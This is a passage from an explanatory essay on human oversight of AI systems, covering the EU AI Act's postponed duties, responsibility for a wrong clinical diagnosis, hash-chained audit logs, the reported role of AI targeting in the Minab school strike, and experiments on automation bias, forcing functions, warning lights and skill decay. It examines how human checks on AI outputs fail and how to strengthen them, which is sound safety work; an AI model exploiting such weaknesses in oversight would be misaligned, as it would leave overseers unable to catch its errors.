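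None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Some recent publications, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still give the old date. The regulation also softens a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

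### Whether an ordinary assistant counts

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software that ranks job applicants or triages emergency patients is high-risk. Diagnostic software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device and the law requires an outside body to assess it. A hospital cannot escape the rules by having a physician sign the output. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification.

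A general assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to classify because people use it for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat it as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted them.

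Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), places more responsibility on the user, arguing that whoever chooses how a system is used defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. The draft guidelines partly support this, since an organisation that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use can acquire those obligations. But the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, which makes it hard to place the whole burden on the user. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

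The two articles therefore probably don't cover a physician who has a chatbot tidy up a letter, but they may well cover a hospital that buys a model sold for diagnosis. Many physicians fall between these two cases. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany. The doctors used language models mostly to get ideas about a diagnosis, mainly through free applications on their own devices. Seven of their practices had no AI of their own. A practice that does not know its doctors are consulting a chatbot is unlikely to have assigned anyone to oversee it.

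### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let public bodies use algorithms in serious decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
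2. The evidence suggests that people often cannot do what the policies expect, which is to notice an algorithm's errors and correct them without adding their own.
3. The condition therefore fails to prevent much of the harm that it is supposed to prevent.
4. It nevertheless makes the algorithm seem safe, which helps public bodies to adopt systems that they could not otherwise justify.
5. When something goes wrong, the body and its supplier can point to the person who was supposed to catch it.

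Green concludes that such policies can be worse than useless because they legitimise flawed systems and shift blame away from those who chose them.

The second premise has the most evidence, though the results vary. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-career radiology residents did far worse when the AI's estimate was wrong, but the more senior ones did hardly any worse. The fourth premise is harder to test because it concerns what public bodies would have done without an oversight rule. Some would have dropped the algorithm, and others would have used it with nobody checking. For the people affected by those unchecked decisions, even a weak check might have been an improvement.

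One reply is that organisations can test and improve oversight. They can insert known errors into the work, measure how many the overseers catch, and then change the screen, the training or the time allowed. Green partly agrees. He would require public bodies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed, and then to submit their case for public review. The disagreement is mainly about what should happen while nobody knows whether the oversight works. Green would make the public body wait, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

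Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend human involvement because people notice things no designer could have listed in advance. In their example, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, but a security officer looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. They also accept that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene because of poor understanding, lack of time or automation bias. Their example depends on the officer looking at the video properly, which Green doubts will happen reliably.

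Other defenders say that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several roles that people play in automated decisions, including giving reasons for a decision and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. EU data protection law already lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the result. A woman who has lost her benefits may reasonably want to explain herself to somebody who can understand her, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software.

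The case for keeping people involved is stronger for appeals than for routine approvals. On appeal, the reviewer hears information the software did not have and has a reason to doubt the first decision. A clerk who approves a few hundred recommendations a day never meets the people concerned. For the appeal to be more than a courtesy, the reviewer also needs the power to change the result. Crootof and colleagues list providing someone who can be held accountable as another role for humans, but this is useful only if that person had a fair chance to prevent the harm.

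### Tracing a wrong recommendation

Suppose the model drafts a diagnosis of infection for a patient whose stomach pain is caused by a clot blocking the blood supply to his bowel. The physician signs the draft, and the patient dies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires that somebody understood both the system and their own responsibility for what it did.

| | Probably understood | Could have changed | May not have known |
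|---|---|---|---|
| The physician who signed | The patient's symptoms, and that the diagnosis was hers | The diagnosis, and whether to order a scan | How often the model misses this disease |
| The hospital's managers | The schedule, the signing rule and earlier complaints | The time allowed, when the draft appears, whether to use the model at all | Why the model makes mistakes, and how carefully staff read its drafts |
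| The developer | The model's test results and known weaknesses | The model, its warnings and its instructions for use | What kinds of patient the hospital sees, and that staff have four minutes |

Nobody in the table knew everything relevant, but that alone does not create a responsibility gap. Whether there is one depends on what each of them did with what they knew. If the developer's tests had shown that the model misses one such clot in five and the developer told no one, responsibility for the death traces back to the developer. If the developer told the managers but they never told the physicians, it traces back to the managers. If the managers passed the warning on and gave the physician time to order a scan, it traces back to her.

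The interviews by Dreher and colleagues suggest that physicians readily accept responsibility. Fourteen of the 17 trainees said that the decision stays with the physician, but they were less sure that they could exercise that responsibility. Three acknowledged that a model had strongly influenced them or nearly done so, and seven thought that general practitioners were especially tempted to accept a model's answers because they often work alone. One pointed out that noticing a wrong answer takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Interviews with 17 volunteers from one German state cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the trainees' position resembles that of the commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, who accept responsibility for a weapon that they overestimate.

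### What an audit trail can prove

To find out who knew what, investigators need records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system whose assistant drafts notes and follow-up plans. Months after the assistant is introduced, the safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results have been getting their follow-up late, and that the assistant had drafted many of their notes. The investigators need to know which version was running, who changed its instructions and when, who approved its expansion from a small trial to more clinics, and how often clinicians accepted a draft almost unchanged. In many organisations this information is scattered across e-mails, settings and suppliers' documents, or nobody kept it.

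The remedy that Ojewale and colleagues propose is a single log, in which each entry contains a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and from the previous entry's fingerprint:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(r<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the i-th record, h<sub>i</sub> is its fingerprint, and H is a standard function that gives a completely different result if one letter changes. Altering an old record changes its fingerprint, which then no longer fits the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or storing fingerprints with an outside service.

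Such a log can prove that a record has not changed since somebody wrote it, but not that the record was true or that nobody left anything out. Ojewale and colleagues also say that it provides the order of events "but not causal explanation". If the hospital changed the model's instructions in March and follow-up got worse in April, the cause could be the new instructions or something else, such as the loss of three nurses.

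The log is least informative about what the physician was thinking. Suppose it shows that she signed the draft 40 seconds after it appeared and changed nothing. She may have examined the patient for ten minutes beforehand and reached the same diagnosis, or she may not have read past the first line.

A log that records the wrong things could even shift more of the blame onto her. Software automatically records clicks in great detail, but a manager's decision to allow four minutes per patient may appear only in meeting notes. Ojewale and colleagues' design would help because it also records approvals and exceptions, including who made each one and why. They have built a small working version but have not tried it in a real investigation. Even with such a log, a hospital that kept its records only for Article 26's minimum of six months might have deleted them before anyone discovered a missed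 cancer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the southern town of Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the same war.

This pace is a good reason to ask how much time the reviewers had for each target, but it is not enough to work out the answer. One team dealing with 1,000 targets in turn over a day would have had less than a minute and a half for each, while 20 teams working at once would have had almost 29 minutes. Analysts may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

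The causes of the Minab strike are in dispute. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and adds that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the unreleased review. The headline names only AI, which goes well beyond the account itself, in which old satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, the American military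 had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

Amodei's first statement is about formal authority. It could be true whether an officer studied fresh images of the site or approved a list at a glance, so it does not show how much control anyone had. His second statement shows how little a developer may know about the use of its model in war. If Anthropic cannot find out whether Claude was involved, its staff cannot be the people who understood the system's part in this strike. Someone in the military may have understood it, but the public accounts do not identify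 anyone who did, nor do they establish that Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target.

Each reported cause would lead an inquiry to different people. Outdated intelligence would lead to whoever kept the target records, ignored warnings to whoever received them, and staffing cuts to the officials who ordered them. "Over-reliance on AI" is the vaguest of the four. It could mean that one officer failed to check a recommendation, or that commanders set a pace at which no officer could have checked it. Blaming the officer in the second case would create a moral crumple zone, while blaming "the AI" would hold no one responsible.

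The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A second system might well catch an out-of-date image, but it would also give the officer another output to judge, and its approval could make a wrong target look more certain. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no sign that early military AI experiments in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians, though those involved older tools in a different war. To decide who should answer for Minab, an inquiry would need to know the dates of the images, what warnings were given and who received them, what, if anything, Maven displayed about the site, and how long the approving officer had to look at it.

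## What keeps or restores control

An employer who wants people to keep control of an automated system needs to know how they are losing it. More time per patient won't help a physician who has forgotten how to diagnose, and retraining won't help one whose hospital makes trouble for her whenever she rejects a language model's draft.

### Making people think first

Some people accept a wrong recommendation even though they could have spotted the error. The usual remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people and makes them think before they can go on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" discourage people from acting on a first impression.

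Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them and picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In each forcing design, people had to do one of three things before they saw the suggestion: give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

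| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The forcing functions also did not improve overall results, which suggests that they made people less accurate when the AI was right. For the three-quarters of questions where it was right, the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient about (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72 per cent of the time with ordinary advice and (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67 per cent with a forcing function. Some of the improvement on questions with wrong advice may therefore have come from people following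 the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

Results are mixed on whether forcing functions help only people who enjoy hard thinking, as their reputation suggests. When the AI was wrong, accuracy at picking the ingredient to replace rose from 8 to 29 per cent among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the rest. Only the first group improved significantly on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

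People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports the view that professionals in medicine or law may put up with the extra effort, but that people doing routine work usually abandon a system that demands it.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people found shortest paths or corrected spelling with an AI's help. They followed wrong suggestions less often when they saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest than when they saw no explanation. But they followed them even less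 often when they saw the full explanation.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on the kind of plan an agent proposes before it starts work. In their study, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before seeing the draft, some answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel harder. Asking both sets may not have helped, and may even have done harm. Users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose its questions by asking users would probably choose the less effective ones.

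Mitchell and colleagues propose giving people who supervise agents deliberate pauses, rotating them, and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Nobody has yet tested these measures together. Pauses could make approval fatigue worse if they come so often that people click through them.

### Who should go first

The most natural forcing function for a physician is to make her own diagnosis before she sees the model's. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend this order for radiologists. They describe a Duke University test, in which Doraiswamy took part, of software that marks swelling and tiny bleeds on brain scans. The software helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms.

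In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 American physicians did better when a version of GPT-4 analysed a written case before them or after them. In both arrangements, the model then compared the two analyses and criticised both. Physicians scored 85 per cent when the model went first, 82 per cent when they went first, and 75 per cent with only conventional resources. The three-point difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the model went first.

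This result seems to count against deciding first, but Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the model's advice, and people who closely follow a model that is usually right will score well. The trial does not show which order would have protected participants better from a wrong diagnosis.

It did reveal a flaw in the usual arrangement for a second opinion. When the model had already seen the physician's three diagnoses, all three appeared in its supposedly independent list in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. A physician might mistake this agreement for confirmation. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the physician and the model each finish their analysis before seeing the other's.

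Physicians took about a minute longer per case when they went first, or a minute and a half longer excluding those who did not follow the instructions. Only the second difference was statistically significant. The added time is modest for cases that take 11 minutes, as these did, but would be large for a physician who has only four minutes per case.

### A warning light from other models

Another approach is to show people which recommendations are most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after their first trial found that trained physicians still followed a language model's errors. They asked 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

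Beside each recommendation, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a numerical rating with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, the researchers planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent.

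Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, they scored about 15 points higher on those. But they may also have trusted the sound recommendations more, which would have raised their scores without making them better at catching errors. The effect of the light alone is unknown because the same physicians saw both cues.

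This remedy protects people from one automated system by adding others. Suppose that 10 of 100 drafts are wrong, and that the light turns red for eight of them and for 12 sound ones. A physician who carefully checks only the red drafts has 20 to read instead of 100 and can catch up to eight errors, which is a much better use of her time than skimming everything. But the other two wrong drafts now come with a reassuring colour, so she is less likely to catch them than before.

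The light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice, but in ordinary use the errors would be the model's own. Other models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes and rate a wrong answer highly. In the plan, GPT-5.1 even helped to rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. A hospital that adopts such a light should test it on errors ChatGPT has actually made, and retest it as the models change.

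### Planting errors on purpose

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, people monitoring an unreliable machine stayed more alert when its reliability kept changing. Planting mistakes in a good system might therefore keep people looking for them, but Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators will stop trusting a computer if a company artificially raises its failure rate. An operator who distrusts a sound system may check everything herself, as in a study Bainbridge cited where the computer's help made performance worse.

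Planting errors is nevertheless the most direct way to find out whether people can catch real ones. Gan and Gan recommend planting them in cases with known answers and counting false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Such tests avoid much of Bainbridge's objection if they take place away from live work and staff know they are being tested. But staff will then probably try harder than usual, so a good score shows that they can catch errors but doesn't show whether they do so on a busy evening. To measure that, a hospital would have to plant errors in real drafts and have somebody ready to remove them before they reached a patient.

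### Rules that require practice

Prompts and warning lights cannot help people judge an answer if those people have lost the skill to do so. American regulators require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to keep in practice. Gan and Gan report that airline pilots may serve only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

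The pilots' rule is easy to enforce, but it requires little. In tests by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, about a quarter of the long-haul captains flew outside the limits for the licensing test, even though the captains were landing at about three times the required rate. The 747 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had more trouble diagnosing strange instrument readings than steering the aircraft, and landings give pilots little practice in diagnosis. The reactor rules cover more because they combine time at work with rehearsed emergencies and a test. Hours alone would prove little, since an operator can spend a whole shift watching a plant run normally.

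A rule is also of little use if nobody knows whether people practise the right thing. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying and was not well placed to determine how often they flew by hand.

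Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If that seemed absurd, she wrote, the company had to provide a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies, using rare events known to the trainer but not the trainee. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

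In a hospital, practice without the model could harm patients. Suppose a language model improves a physician's diagnoses by about 12 percentage points, as in Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's experiment. If she worked without it on every tenth patient, those patients' diagnoses would be about 12 points worse, and her overall average would fall by about 1.2 points. If she wrote her own diagnosis before seeing the model's, she would get the practice and the patient would still get the model's help. Nobody has shown how many such cases she would need to keep her skill.

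### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan's mathematical model treats the ability to catch errors as a stock that shrinks unless people renew it:

K<sub>t+1</sub> = qK<sub>t</sub> + u<sub>t</sub>

Here K<sub>t</sub> is the staff's skill in period t, q is the share of that skill that survives to the next period, and u<sub>t</sub> is the skill added by practice and training that has just taken effect. Training that begins when a system fails adds to skill only in later periods.

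If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training needs four periods to take effect, they need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372 times the minimum skill. If training needed six periods, they would have to start with 1 ÷ 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.69 times the minimum. They could start lower if training already under way was due to finish in time, or if doing the work by hand during the failure restored their skill.

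The model also explains why an organisation might let this reserve run down. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the share of errors that staff and an automated checker catch together is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where 0.25 stands for what people can detect without special training, G is the information from the checker, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The figure 1.645 corresponds to raising a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound work. When the checker fails, G drops to zero.

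With a strong checker (G = 16) and little staff skill (K = 0.48), the formula gives a detection rate of Φ(√16.73 − 1.645), or 99.3 per cent. Raising skill to 5.12 would increase this only to 99.9 per cent. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), the same increase in skill would raise detection from 53 to 87 per cent. An organisation with the strong checker therefore gains little from paying for training until the checker fails.

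Gan and Gan calculated how much skill organisations would keep if they minimised the combined cost of errors, practice and training.

| Checker | Skill kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

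All these figures come from a simulation with invented parameters. They assume that everybody knows when the checker has failed, that errors are no more common during the failure, and that nobody times errors to exploit it. They also assume that the checker and the staff contribute separate evidence and that the staff use the checker's evidence fully. The experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt this last assumption. The table, unlike the reserve example, assumes that staff lose 15 per cent of their skill each period and that training takes effect in the next one, so they recover quickly. If training took longer to work, the organisation with the strong checker would be exposed for longer.

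The organisations in the table have reason to be careful, because they bear the full harm of every error. Over the long run, the one with the strong checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker, 8.8 per cent against 15.0 per cent. An organisation with the medium checker that bears only 30 per cent of the harm keeps even less skill, and when the checker first fails it catches 23 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent. A hospital that can leave most of the blame with the physician who signed may be in a similar position.

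An organisation could instead set a minimum share of errors that its staff must be able to catch without the checker. Guaranteeing that they always catch at least half would raise costs at the organisation with the strong checker to about 15 per cent above the lowest possible level. It could also have staff flag more work when the checker fails and accept more false alarms. If they flagged 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, they would immediately catch 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5 per cent. In a hospital, that would mean sending many more healthy patients for scans, which is expensive but does not depend on skills the staff have lost.

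To apply the model, a hospital would have to measure its physicians' skill, which takes many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 sound cases could distinguish staff who catch half the errors from staff who catch 90 per cent. The same test could not detect the skill lost in a single period. A hospital that tests each physician on a few dozen cases a year could therefore miss a slow decline for a long time.

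### Giving workers a say

All these measures leave the employer in charge of the rules. If the physician lacks control because administrators decided when the draft appears and how long she has to read it, a warning light won't give her control. She needs some influence over those decisions.

Workers can gain control in several ways. In participatory design, the people who will use a system help shape it before and after it arrives. In a collective agreement on technology, an employer commits to negotiating with a union over how it introduces a system and what it does with the data. A protected right to refuse lets a worker reject a recommendation without a penalty or extra paperwork. For the physician, participatory design could change the screen, a collective agreement could change the four-minute schedule, and a right to refuse could abolish the report she must file after every rejection.

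Union pressure has had mixed results. It kept the programming of a machine tool with the toolmakers at General Motors, but not at Ford.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw a language-model assistant on a university statistics course for three months. The assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it had behaved. In a workshop halfway through, the tutors complained that the work was repetitive, that they had little contact with students or each other, and that they could not see whether their comments made any difference.

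The researchers responded with six changes to the software. One let tutors filter the conversations and focus on those they thought worth reading, which made the work more interesting. Another let them share conversations with each other, which gave them a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered, with good reason, since the researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes.

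The tutors had named the problems, but other people decided what to change. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors got a better view of the assistant but little causal power over it. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot make up for this missing link between the overseer and the system. The study did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so it is evidence about the quality of their work, not its results.

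Nobody appears to have tested whether a protected right to refuse reduces errors. Such a right would remove one reason to accept a doubtful draft, but it would also protect physicians who reject good advice out of habit or pride. A hospital could still record rejections and compare them with patient outcomes, as long as it used the results to improve the model and the training rather than to discipline individuals.

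Employers have reasons to resist all three. Negotiation delays a system that may help patients, and staff may defend a task because it protects their jobs, even when a machine does it better. The second reason is strongest where the machine alone also does better than a person working with it.

### When to remove the human check

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article by Emanuel and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, presents the case for removing the physician from some decisions. Emanuel and colleagues rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI at a task, working together improved the results. When the AI was better, adding a person made them worse. They argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, in taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests,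 prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

A simple calculation shows how a competent reviewer can do harm. Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, r the share of those that she corrects, and s the share of sound drafts that she spoils. She reduces the number of errors only if

p × r > (1 − p) × s

Suppose she corrects 30 per cent of the wrong drafts:

- if 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, she corrects 3 in every 100, so she helps as long as she spoils fewer than 3 of the 90 sound ones, or 3.3 per cent;
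- if 1 per cent are wrong, she corrects 0.3 in every 100, so she must spoil fewer than 0.3 of the 99 sound ones, or 0.3 per cent.

As models improve, a reviewer who used to help can therefore become a source of error without getting any worse at her job.

The medical evidence for going this far is weaker than the headline figures suggest. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, while physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of them. A Microsoft system also did far better than physicians on 56 hard cases, but Medical Economics notes that those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Nearly all the data come from written or simulated cases, in which the model does not have to get the facts from a patient. Two of the four authors also have a commercial interest in autonomous care. But developers have since replaced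 the models in these studies with stronger ones, so the comparison may now favour AI more.

Everett and colleagues' trial suggests that people need not make a good model's results worse if the work is arranged well. GPT-4 alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 85 and 82 per cent that physicians scored with its help. But the physicians did not clearly improve on the model, and they took more than ten minutes a case.

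Removing the physician also removes someone who can notice that the model has begun to fail on a new kind of patient and who can answer for the decision. According to epocrates, American payment, regulation and liability rules are all still written for decisions that involve a clinician. A hospital that let the model act alone would need somebody with the authority to switch it off and another way to detect its failures, such as regular laboratory tests on a random sample of patients.

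Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about industrial plants by considering how quickly failures develop. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, the automatic system should shut it down without waiting for the operator. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can take over manually. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, operators cannot respond in time, and the plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. She wrote that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

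The same reasoning applies to a treatment that cannot be undone. If the model is not reliable enough to order the treatment alone, and the physician has no time to check the order, her signature does not make the order safe. The hospital should either give her time to check or not use the model for that decision.
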